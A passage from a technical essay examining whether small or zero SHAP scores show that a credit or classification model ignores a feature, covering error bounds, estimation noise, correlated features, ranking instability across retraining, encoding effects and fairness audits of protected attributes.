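For more features, the proof expresses a feature's SHAP value as a difference $A-B$. Here $A$ is a weighted average of the values of coalitions that include the feature, and $B$ is the corresponding average for coalitions that leave it out. $B$ can't vary with the feature, because SHAP fills in the feature's value in all the coalitions in $B$. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, then $A=B$, so $A$ can't vary with the feature either.

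The remaining step is to show that the model also ignores the feature. One of the terms in $A$ is the model's own output, with a weight of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. Other terms might cancel its variation, and most of the paper's mathematics is for ruling this out. Each term comes from averaging the model over some of its features. When features are correlated, the order of the averaging steps matters, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebra, which deals with operations whose order matters. They show that two different models never produce the same $A$. A model that ignores the feature produces an $A$ that ignores it, and a dimension count shows that every $A$ that ignores the feature comes from a model that does. So if $A$ ignores the feature, the model does too.

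The theorem also covers unshuffled SHAP when every combination of feature values can occur, because the data then already span the extended support. This is why the SHAP values in the admissions example could not be zero for all four kinds of applicant. Real tables seldom meet this condition, since even twenty yes/no features have more than a million combinations, and many of those are impossible for a real person.

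If several features have exact zeros on the extended support, an analyst can also remove them all at once. On real data, removing several features together can go wrong even when any one of them could be removed alone. In the file with two identical income columns, the lender can drop either column but not both.

### Scores that are small but not zero

An exact zero mostly turns up for features that the program never reads. For the rest, the lender needs to know what a small score guarantees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound for models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's aggregate SHAP value on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

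$$\mathbb{E}^*\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the star means that the average runs over shuffled data.

The factor $d^2$ grows quickly.

| Number of features | Guaranteed error if the score is 0.001 | Score needed to guarantee an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.000025 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.000004 |

With 20 features, a SHAP score of 0.001 guarantees only that the mean squared error is below 0.4. That guarantee is useless because a program that ignored every feature and always answered 1/2 would have an error of at most 0.25. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the SHAP score would have to be below 0.000025, which is an average contribution of 0.015 points to a credit score with a 600-point range. Even a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1, enough to change a predicted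 default risk from 20 percent to 30 percent.

Small scores can go with large errors when there are many features, although the bound is surely loose for many models. Suppose that 20 yes/no features are independent coin tosses, and that the model outputs 1 if an even number of them are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The expected output stays at 1/2 until the last feature is revealed. A feature contributes only if it comes last, which happens in one order out of 20, and it then contributes 1/2 or −1/2. Its SHAP value is therefore 0.025 or −0.025 in every case, and its aggregate is 0.025. Without that feature, no prediction does better than always answering 1/2, which has an error of 0.25.

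The proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues contains a more useful bound, which is that the error is at most $d^2$ times the mean *squared* SHAP value. They then replace the squares with absolute values, which are at least as large because SHAP values here lie between −1 and 1. This second step can make the bound much looser. If a feature has a SHAP value of 0.001 or −0.001 for everyone, its mean square is 0.000001, and with 20 features the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.0004 instead of 0.4. If the feature instead has a SHAP value of 1 for one case in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, its aggregate is the same, but its mean square is 0.001 and the squared bound is also 0.4. Averaging the squares as well is therefore worthwhile, and it takes no extra runs of the model. For the coin-toss model, the squared bound is 400 × 0.000625 = 0.25, exactly the true error, so no smaller factor than $d^2$ would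 work for all models.

Both versions also average the error over shuffled rows, which is a harder problem for the lender. This doesn't matter if the features are independent, because shuffled rows then look like real ones. But if the features are strongly dependent, rows like the real ones may be a tiny part of the shuffled data. For example, if ten yes/no columns always match and each has as many yeses as noes, every real row is all yeses or all noes, but only about one in 500 shuffled rows is. An error of 0.25 on every real row and none elsewhere would average about 0.0005 over the shuffled data. A guarantee of a very small average error could therefore still allow large errors for the people who actually apply.

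This doesn't affect the exact-zero theorem, because if the output never varies with the feature on any combination, it doesn't vary with it on the real ones. For small scores, the lender also needs to know how much more common each combination is in the real data than in the shuffled data. If none is more than twice as common, as in the four-point example, the error on real data is at most twice the error on shuffled data. With dozens of correlated columns, I expect the ratio to be enormous and hard to estimate.

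The guarantee also applies only to imitating the existing model, not to predicting outcomes. Sarpong and Commey warn against using any global Shapley score to select features, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which Shapley's axioms don't make a score suitable for that purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer their own procedure, shuffling, to people who will use SHAP for this anyway.

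### Errors in the score itself

So far the SHAP values have been exact. With 20 features, an exact calculation needs the values of about a million coalitions for each case, so most software estimates SHAP values instead. KernelSHAP, the most popular method that works for any model, draws coalitions at random and fills in the missing features from background data. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from whether each feature is in the coalition. Each feature's coefficient is its estimated SHAP value.

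Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a version of their bound for these estimates. If the aggregate KernelSHAP score on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, the error of the best substitute without the feature is below

$$d^2(\varepsilon+\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the largest gap, over all features, between the aggregate score computed from the sample and the value it would approach with unlimited data. They stress that the result holds whether or not KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values well. In practice this makes little difference, because Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show that the estimates converge to the exact values as the number of sampled coalitions grows.

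The size of the estimation error $\eta$ matters more. The bound multiplies it by $d^2$ too, so with 20 features and a target error of 0.01, the score and $\eta$ together must stay below 0.000025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no formula for $\eta$ and cite Covert and Lee as evidence that it is small. Those results are encouraging but were not meant to meet such a strict standard. Covert and Lee estimated the SHAP values for one prediction on census data 250 times and found that nearly all the error was random rather than systematic. They proved that the variance of a modified version of KernelSHAP falls in proportion to the number of coalitions, and the original seems to behave the same way. Reducing the typical error to a hundredth of its size would therefore take 10,000 times as many coalitions.

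The documentation for Seldon's *KernelSHAP* gives a default of 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature, or 2,088 for 20 features. Whether this is enough depends on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the estimates are exact if each feature adds the same amount to every coalition and the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine the regression. For models in general, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for $d$ features, on the order of $d\log^4 d$ coalitions are enough for the error to follow its simple large-sample formula. This is far fewer than the $2^d$ that exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the error is small.

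Better estimators can reduce the error in SHAP values. Covert and Lee reduce the variance by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of all the features it leaves out. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) tests a method that approximates the coalition values with a tree-based model. Given enough samples, the method's errors were sometimes several orders of magnitude below those of a leading competitor. An R package described on RDocumentation computes exact values quickly for up to eight features, and for more features it keeps sampling until the standard errors are small.

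Random noise usually raises an aggregate score, because estimates that scatter around zero have a positive mean absolute value. Noise is therefore more likely to give an unused feature a positive score than to give a used feature a score of zero. But some software settings can produce false zeros. Seldon's implementation can apply a penalty that shrinks small coefficients to exactly zero, or return only a chosen number of features, such as ten. Covert and Lee note that the original SHAP package offers such a penalty too. If these settings narrowly excluded a feature for every applicant, its aggregate score would be zero even though the model used it, so an analyst who wants to interpret low scores should turn them off.

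A confidence interval would help to separate a small score from noise. Until recently, no method existed for computing one for mean absolute SHAP values, according to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. They construct one for a slightly different quantity, the score a feature would get if the model were the true relationship between the features and the average outcome. Errors in estimating that relationship carry over into a simple average of SHAP values, so their method adds terms to correct for these errors.

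This method is harder to apply to low scores. The absolute value function has a kink at zero, where the SHAP values of an unimportant feature lie, so Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. If the feature is irrelevant for everyone, the usual normal approximation also fails, because the variance it depends on is zero. They therefore set a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. They also assume that recombining different people's features produces no combinations that are impossible in the real data. The four-point example violates this assumption, so the interval isn't guaranteed to be valid for the kind of data in which a feature can score zero while the model relies on it.

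## How do correlated features push a score down?

When correlated features carry the same information, SHAP splits the credit for it among them, which can lower each feature's score. This can happen in much more ordinary models than the one in the four-point example, where the misleading zero depended on unusual outputs at feature combinations that never occur.

### One signal in many columns

Suppose the lender's file lists each applicant's month-end account balance for the last 25 months, and balances hardly change from month to month. One linear model uses only the latest balance and adds 50 points per thousand. Another uses all 25 balances and adds 2 points per thousand for each. The two models give almost everyone the same score. But interventional SHAP values in a linear model are proportional to the weights, so each balance in the second model gets about 1/25 of the credit that the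 latest balance gets in the first.

If the model uses only the 25 balance columns and spreads importance evenly across them, each holds 4 percent of the total, and an analyst who discards every feature below 5 percent will discard them all. Most models also use other features, so fewer copies are enough to push each one below the cut-off. For example, if a signal accounts for 40 percent of the total and the model spreads it evenly over nine columns, each column holds about 4.4 percent.

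Each of these low scores is accurate on its own. As with the two identical income columns, the model could do without any one balance but not without all of them. Shuffling the columns doesn't reveal this, because a column's aggregate score in a linear model depends only on its weight and its set of values, and shuffling changes neither. Adding up each applicant's 25 SHAP values before taking absolute values would recover the full score, which is one reason to test correlated features as a group.

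Groups of correlated features are common in real tables. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 71 had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They also examined a Taiwanese dataset on credit-card default that includes six monthly bill amounts, with correlations of up to 0.95.

### The same model under two versions of SHAP

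Under conditional SHAP, credit can spread even if the model uses only one of the columns. Kumar and colleagues work this out for a linear model with two features,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2,$$

where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\alpha$ is their correlation. The interventional SHAP value of feature 1 is $\beta_1x_1$, whatever the correlation. For the conditional value, note that knowing $x_1$ changes the expected value of feature 2 from 0 to $\alpha x_1$. If feature 1 is revealed first, it therefore contributes $\beta_1x_1+\alpha\beta_2x_1$. If it comes second, the known value of feature 2 has already led us to expect $\alpha x_2$ for it, so it contributes only $\beta_1x_1-\alpha\beta_1x_2$. The average is

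$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\alpha(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)}{2}.$$

The table applies this to two models, with a correlation of 0.8 and both inputs equal to 1.

| Model | Feature | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_2$ | Feature 1 (unused) | 0 | 1.2 |
| | Feature 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| $-2x_1+3x_2$ | Feature 1 | −2 | 0 |
| | Feature 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the first model, the unused feature takes 1.2 of the 3 points from the one that the model uses. More unused columns would take more of the credit. If the table also held 24 exact copies of feature 2 that the model never used, whichever of the 25 columns came first in an ordering would get all the credit, so the column in use would get 4 percent on average. Interventional SHAP would still give that column all the credit. A conditional score therefore depends partly on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. When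 Chen and colleagues added body mass index, which their mortality model did not use, to the explanation, the relative importance of the other features fell.

In the second model, a feature can get a conditional SHAP score of zero even though the model uses it. A high value of feature 1 lowers the output directly, but it also tends to come with a high value of feature 2, which raises the output. These effects cancel for some people but not all, and feature 1's aggregate score falls from 1.6 under interventional SHAP to 0.4 under conditional SHAP.

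The Shapley residual helps detect this. Both models are additive, so their interventional residuals are zero, but conditional residuals also respond to dependence in the data. For the model $x_1+3x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, Kumar and colleagues find a conditional residual of $2\alpha$ for each feature, which grows in proportion to the correlation. Strong correlation also makes conditional values harder to estimate. In three-feature simulations by Chen and colleagues, the estimates converged more slowly as the correlation rose.

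### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues describe the choice as one between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". The argument for being true to the model relies on Sundararajan and Najmi's stricter version of the dummy property, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. Conditional SHAP satisfies Shapley's original property but violates the stricter one, as the unused feature above shows. Interventional SHAP satisfies both, but it has the drawback shown in the four-point example.

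The case for explaining the data rather than the model is strongest when the particular model doesn't matter, as in the search for genes behind a drug response. A sparse model may keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a score of zero for the others reflects the model more than the biology. Changing the model can also credit the whole group, as conditional SHAP does. Chen and colleagues also replaced the sparse model, fitted by lasso, with an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated features together. The elastic net spread its weight over correlated genes, and interventional SHAP values spread credit over them too.

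*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which fills in the missing features with the values they would take if someone set the known features in the real world. The result therefore depends on why the features are correlated. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, setting one doesn't affect the other, and the Shapley values equal the interventional ones. If each feature affects the other, the Shapley values equal the conditional ones. Suppose the unused feature in the first model is education and the other is income. If education raises income but income doesn't affect education, education gets 1.2, because more education would raise the model's output through income. If the whole correlation came from parents' wealth, education would get 0. This distinction is useful to someone deciding what to change, but it requires causal knowledge that a table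 of applicants usually can't provide.

The dispute is still open, and Ferrara called the choice "a source of controversy" in 2026. Still, the lender's sentence about postcode calls for interventional values if it is about what the program uses. Conditional values are closer to a claim about the information postcode carries, but even there a low score is weak evidence, because opposing effects can cancel.

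### Retraining can swap the scores

The effects described so far don't require the model to change. But when two features carry nearly the same information, training can put most of the weight on either one, and a new random seed or a slightly different sample may determine which.

Caraker and colleagues prove that this rules out a feature ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. They call a ranking faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. Suppose training can produce one model in which income scores higher than account balance and another in which balance scores higher. A complete ranking has to put one first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps income first for both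 models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

The argument is short, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean. It assumes that training can produce both kinds of model, which they show is true if training involves chance and treats the two features symmetrically, and if swapping the features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Each order then occurs half the time. Real features are seldom so evenly matched. For unequal features, they estimate the share of models that reverse the usual order as $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap across training runs. A gap of one standard deviation gives reversals in 16 percent of models, and a gap of two gives 2 percent.

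How far apart two matched features end up depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it removes much of the signal they share, and later trees gain less by splitting on the other. Caraker and colleagues derive that the first feature outscores its twin by a factor of

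$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\rho=0.9$ the factor is 5.3, which would leave the twin with 16 percent of the pair's credit.

This formula assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it and that these splits capture all of the shared signal. Neither assumption holds well in practice. With XGBoost, a boosting program, the measured ratio of split counts at $\rho=0.9$ ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Part of the reason is that one split captures at most 64 percent of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Correcting for this lowers the predicted factor to 2.1 for trees with a single split, close to the measured 2.0.

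A random forest trains its trees independently, so nearly identical features get nearly equal shares of the credit, which dilutes each one's score. Lasso gives two equally predictive but imperfectly correlated features equal weights when data are plentiful. In small samples, or when the columns are almost identical, it can arbitrarily set one of them to zero. Caraker and colleagues overstate this when they say that training keeps one feature of a correlated group and sets the rest to exactly zero at any positive correlation.

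### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumours. Two of the features, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped at a rate of 48 percent. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 flipped at a rate above 10 percent. Part of this came from testing the models on different cases, since the number fell to 102 when the test cases stayed the same.

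Neural networks were less stable, with 380 of the 435 pairs above the 10 percent threshold. Because KernelSHAP estimates contain random noise, Caraker and colleagues also recalculated the scores of a single network 20 times with different background data. Only 47 pairs then exceeded the threshold, so most of the instability came from retraining.

For a lender, such flips could change the reasons it gives to rejected applicants. Caraker and colleagues compared 25 models in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five income features with correlations of 0.7. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43 percent would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

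In the survey, 52 of 77 datasets (68 percent) had at least one pair of correlated features whose order flipped at a rate above 10 percent across 20 models. These included 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 others. Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because a pair with a true rate of exactly 10 percent has only a 32 percent chance of exceeding the threshold in 20 models. (Elsewhere they put this chance at 60 percent, which by their own calculations is the figure for a true rate of 15 percent.) But the survey is also likely to have counted some datasets as unstable by mistake. A pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, and one such pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable. With ten independent pairs of this kind, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is 54 percent.

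Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a Lending Club dataset, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age always ranked higher and contributed about three times as much. XGBoost gives the same model every time if the data and settings are fixed and it uses no random subsampling.

### A reversed order is not a score near zero

The theorem is about the order of two features, but the lender wants to know whether one score is close to zero. The order can be unstable even when neither score is close to zero. The two tumour measurements swapped order in almost half of the comparisons, yet their average scores were 0.94 and 0.90, so nobody would have discarded either as unimportant.

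In the linear model, instability can produce a low score under interventional SHAP. Suppose that two features have a correlation of 0.9, and that one training run puts a weight of 4 on the first and 0 on the second, while the next run swaps the weights. When both inputs are 1, interventional SHAP gives the features 4 and 0 in the first run and 0 and 4 in the second. Conditional SHAP gives 2.2 and 1.8, then 1.8 and 2.2. The order reverses in both versions, but only interventional scores drop to zero. A zero correctly describes the feature's role in that model but is almost no evidence of its role in the next one, which matters for audits of protected attributes as well as for feature selection.

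Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP doesn't restore a stable ranking when the two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. It is less clear how different the effects must be before the ranking becomes stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the flip rate is 48 percent in one of their two tables and zero in the other. They also ran the experiments in the SHAP package's interventional mode, which they acknowledge is not an exact implementation of conditional SHAP, so the results can't establish how conditional SHAP behaves.

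### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains about 25 models with different random seeds, calculates aggregate SHAP scores for each, and averages them. This changes the explanation but not the deployed model. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 19 percent to 4 percent. Averaging can't give two exactly matched features a stable order, so DASH reports a tie when two scores differ by less than about two standard errors.

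Averaging 25 models is not always enough. The flip rate for the two tumour measurements was still 30 percent with 25 models and was reported as zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was the same. Caraker and colleagues' formula for the number of models needed gives an estimate of about 120 for this pair.

Averaging scores over many models also doesn't fix dilution. If each of 25 matched columns takes most of the credit in some models and little in the rest, the average gives each column 4 percent of the group's total. These low scores are reproducible, so a 5 percent cut-off discards the whole group every time. The average also describes the training procedure rather than the model in use. If the deployed model ignores postcode but half of the other models rely on it, postcode will still get a substantial average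 score. That score is useful to someone who plans to retrain, but it can't show whether the deployed model uses postcode.

### How a feature is encoded

How an analyst represents a feature can also change its score, even without another feature involved. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99 (the text of the paper gives −0.59). They then grouped age into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its band. With the same model, age's score fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

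Suppose a model adds 2 points for each year of age and the average applicant is 45. A 30-year-old gets a SHAP value of −30. If the analyst puts her in a band for people under 50, with a median of 40, and the average stays at 45, the value shrinks to −10. But the SHAP values now add up to the score the model would give a 40-year-old, not to her actual score.

Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and searched for the age bands that made age look least important. With two bands, the SHAP values still added up to the model's original decision for 89 percent of people, and with seven bands for 95 percent. In a second task, predicting who had public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought race's score close to zero, and the explanations still matched the decision in 98 percent of cases. Someone who receives only the processed data and the scores might not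 notice that the grouping had lowered them.

When Hwang and colleagues instead retrained the model on banded ages, age's average score was lower with few bands and rose as they added more. For some people, its rank changed by as much as 20 places. A low score is more defensible here, though only for age in those bands, because a model given only "under 50" can't treat a 30-year-old differently from a 49-year-old.

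Software often converts a category such as postcode to one-hot columns, with one yes/no column for each value, and this can also make the feature look unimportant. Suppose there are 500 equally common postcodes, and a linear model adds 50 points for half of them and subtracts 50 for the rest. Postcode then moves every applicant's score by 50 points. But each column is "no" for 499 applicants out of 500, so its aggregate SHAP score is only 0.2 points, and all 500 columns look unimportant when the lender reads them one by one. Hwang and colleagues deal with this by adding up the SHAP values of all the columns that belong to one feature. If the lender does this for each applicant before taking absolute values, postcode's aggregate score is the full 50 points.

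## Does a low score for a protected attribute show that decisions do not depend on it?

A lender that leaves ethnicity out of its model gets no SHAP value for ethnicity, but its decisions can still depend on ethnicity through a proxy. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from ethnic group A live in the north of a town, compared with 20 of 100 from group B. A model that uses only the district and approves everyone from the north approves 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a demographic parity gap of 60 percentage points.

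The lender could add ethnicity to the explanation as an unused column. Interventional SHAP would give it zero for every applicant, correctly showing that the program does not use ethnicity as an input. Under conditional SHAP, learning that an applicant belongs to group A raises the expected approval rate from 50 to 80 percent if the district is not yet known, and changes nothing if it is. Averaging the two cases gives ethnicity a score of 0.15 for everyone in group A and, by the same calculation, −0.15 for everyone in group B.

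### Use, influence and outcome

A model uses a protected attribute directly if changing that attribute alone can change the output. The attribute influences the output indirectly if the model uses other features that reflect it, as the district reflects ethnicity. A disparity in outcomes is a difference between the groups' results, whatever its cause.

A model can use a protected attribute directly without producing a disparity. Suppose half the applicants are women, and their scores would average 20 points less than men's because their incomes are lower. Suppose also that the two sets of scores otherwise have the same spread. If the model adds 20 points for every woman, the gap disappears. Interventional SHAP then gives sex a value of 10 for each woman and −10 for each man, so sex has a high SHAP score even though the outcomes for men and women are equal.

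Indirect influence is harder to separate from a disparity with an acceptable cause. Ferrara gives the example of a system whose output correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be relevant to the task. Education and district have the same statistical role in these two examples, so calling one a legitimate criterion and the other a proxy requires a judgement about what the decision should be based on.

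An auditor who has made that judgement can test for any remaining association with CONDOR, a method from Ferrara's thesis for ranking systems whose inner workings the auditor can't see. CONDOR removes whatever the observed features chosen by the auditor can explain from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then measures the association that remains between them. If the auditor includes all the model's inputs other than the protected attribute, any association that truly remains must come from direct use of that attribute. If the auditor includes only the inputs they consider legitimate, the association can also come from proxies.

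### When a zero is enough

There is one setting in which a SHAP value of zero rules out both direct use and indirect influence. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, consider a linear model in which the protected attribute $Z$ is one of the features and takes at least two values. If all the features are independent, they prove that

$$\phi_Z=0\text{ for every case}\iff f(X)\perp Z\iff \phi(X)\perp Z,$$

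where $\phi(X)$ is the list of SHAP values of all the features and $\perp$ means "is independent of". In words, the protected attribute scores zero for everyone exactly when the model's output is independent of it, and also exactly when the SHAP values taken together are.

The proof uses the shortcut for linear models, in which a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Since the attribute varies, its SHAP value can be zero for everyone only if its weight is zero. The model then computes its output only from the other features, which are independent of the attribute, so the output is also independent of it. If the weight isn't zero, the attribute shifts the output, and the other features can't offset the shift because they don't vary with the attribute.

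The theorem relies heavily on the assumption of independence. A proxy is by definition a feature that isn't independent of the protected attribute, so the theorem applies only where there are no proxies.

The assumption that the model is linear matters less, at least for someone who wants to rely on a score of zero. When features are independent, the theorem on the extended support covers any model, so a feature with a score of zero everywhere has no effect on the output. But in models with interactions, equal approval rates do not imply a score of zero. Suppose that sex and another feature, each coded as 0 or 1, are independent fair coin tosses, and that the lender approves applicants for whom exactly one is 1. Both sexes have an approval rate of one half, yet sex has a SHAP value of 1/4 or −1/4 for everyone.

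Mougan and colleagues also give an example in which the theorem fails because the features are dependent. Feature 1 takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, so it is either 1 or 4. The model is linear in feature 1 and doesn't use the protected attribute. In the simplest case, the score is the value of feature 1.

| Protected attribute | Possible scores | Average score | Interventional SHAP of the attribute | Conditional SHAP of the attribute |
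|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interventional value is zero because the model doesn't take the attribute as an input, and the conditional value is zero because knowing someone's group leaves their expected score at 0. But anyone who knows the score can work out the group. If the lender approves scores above 0, it approves half of each group, but if it approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of one group and nobody in the other.

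Conditional SHAP misses the dependence only because positive and negative scores balance exactly within each group. Interventional SHAP would miss it even without such a coincidence.

### Predicting the group from the SHAP values

Mougan and colleagues therefore propose looking at the SHAP values of all the other features. They say that a model achieves equal treatment if these values, taken together, have the same distribution in every protected group.

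To test this, they split the data into three parts. They train the model on the first part and calculate its SHAP values on the second. They then train another model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict each person's group from those SHAP values, leaving out the SHAP value of the protected attribute. Finally, they test the inspector on the third part.

The AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures the inspector's success. It is the probability that the inspector gives a random member of the group it is meant to detect a higher score than a random member of the other group, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. If the SHAP values are independent of the group, every inspector has a true AUC of 0.5, so a result significantly above 0.5 is evidence against equal treatment.

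The inspector needs all the SHAP values together. Suppose a model subtracts one fair coin toss from another, and a person's group depends on whether the two tosses match. Each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, so an auditor who compared the groups one feature at a time would find no difference, even though the output is always 0 for people whose tosses match and never 0 for the others.

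Equal treatment implies that the model's output is independent of the group, because the SHAP values add up to the output minus its average. But an output that is independent of the group does not imply equal treatment. Suppose the model adds two features, and feature 1 is about 2 and feature 2 about −2 in group A, with the reverse in group B. The outputs can have identical distributions in both groups, yet an inspector could easily tell the groups apart from the SHAP values, because feature 1 raises the output for group A and lowers it for group B.

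In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Mougan and colleagues gave a model three features, one of which was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on that feature, but stayed near 0.5 when it didn't. Inspectors trained on the features themselves gave false positives in the second case, because they detected the correlated feature whether or not the model used it.

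They then tested models of four outcomes on US census data: income, employment, whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and whether someone lives at the same address as a year earlier. The table compares an inspector that uses the SHAP values with one that uses only the model's output, for a few of the racial group pairs they tested.

| Outcome | Groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from output alone |
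|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Income | Black and Mixed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Employment | White and Other | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Commute | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address | Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |

When people in the income data were assigned to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. In the commute data, the SHAP values revealed something about whether a person was Asian or Black, even though the model's output revealed almost nothing about it. In the income model, education contributed strongly to the differences between groups, and hours worked contributed less.

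An AUC well above 0.5 shows that features contribute differently to the groups' scores. As the commute result shows, it doesn't mean that the scores themselves differ. It also doesn't mean that the model applies different rules to the groups. In the two-feature example, the model uses the same formula for everyone, and only the groups' inputs differ.

Blind peer review, which Mougan and colleagues use to illustrate equal treatment, could fail their test. Referees judge papers only on quality and don't know the author's country. But if papers from one country were better on average, the referees would accept more of them, and the process would fail the test because acceptance rates differed between countries.

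*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, uses a definition that avoids this problem. It compares only people with the same task-relevant features, and requires their explanations to have the same distribution in each group. Blind referees could pass that test, but someone must first decide which features are relevant.

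An AUC close to 0.5 is weaker evidence, because a different inspector might get a higher AUC. For one boosted-tree model of income, the AUC was 0.63 with a decision tree as the inspector and 0.82 with logistic regression, the best choice there. But logistic regression can't detect the dependence in the example where the protected attribute is the square of feature 1. One group's SHAP values are −1 and 1 and the other's are −2 and 2, so no inspector whose score only rises or only falls with the SHAP value can beat 0.5. A tree that splits values near zero from the rest would separate the groups perfectly.

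In a comparison using linear models, the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP made almost no difference to the AUC. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the conditional values that the software calculates for a linear model are weighted sums of the same inputs as the interventional ones, and a linear inspector can generally compensate for different weights.

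The inspector also has a practical advantage over the equalized odds gap because it doesn't require the true outcomes. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, therefore recommends it for checking models already in use. It does require each person's group, at least for a test sample.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that explains a model from the outside after training can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. One reason they give is that observational data can't establish how a protected attribute affects an explanation without causal assumptions. They also cite researchers who deliberately built discriminatory models whose SHAP values looked harmless. An inspector trained on those values could miss the discrimination too.

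### Race in the Adult income data

Even when a protected attribute is in the model, it can have a low score while the disparity is large. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) present a tool that checks a dataset for bias by training a small neural network on it. They applied it to Adult, a set of 32,561 records from the 1994 US census used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The network's inputs included age, race, sex and native country.

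Race had an aggregate SHAP score of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for years of education, 0.690 for age and 0.688 for marital status. But the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564. This ratio is the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact.

If the effect of race were additive, direct use of race could hardly explain a ratio that low. If a tenth of the people belonged to the disadvantaged group, an aggregate SHAP score of 0.010 log-odds would correspond to a difference of about 0.056 between the groups, which changes the odds of a favourable prediction by only 6 percent. Interactions that cancel in the SHAP values could hide a larger effect.

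Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race influences the predictions through proxies. This is plausible, since the network's inputs also include native country, marital status and education. But they do not report removing or scrambling a suspected proxy to see whether the ratio improves. An accurate model would also reproduce, through the same features, any racial difference in incomes in the 1994 data, so whether to call this proxy discrimination depends again on which features one accepts as legitimate.

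The ratio is also uncertain. It comes from a sample of 500 people, and Ferrara warns that such figures are unreliable when one of the groups is small. The tool splits every protected attribute into two groups at a numerical cut-off. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that this is unsuitable for attributes with more than two values, and race has five in this dataset. The result also comes from the tool's own network, and a lender's model trained on the same data might behave differently.

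For each person, the tool also varied the four protected attributes while keeping everything else fixed. On average, a person's lowest predicted probability of a high income was 58 percent of their highest. The network's predictions therefore depend directly and substantially on at least one of the four attributes, but given the SHAP scores, much of this could be due to age.

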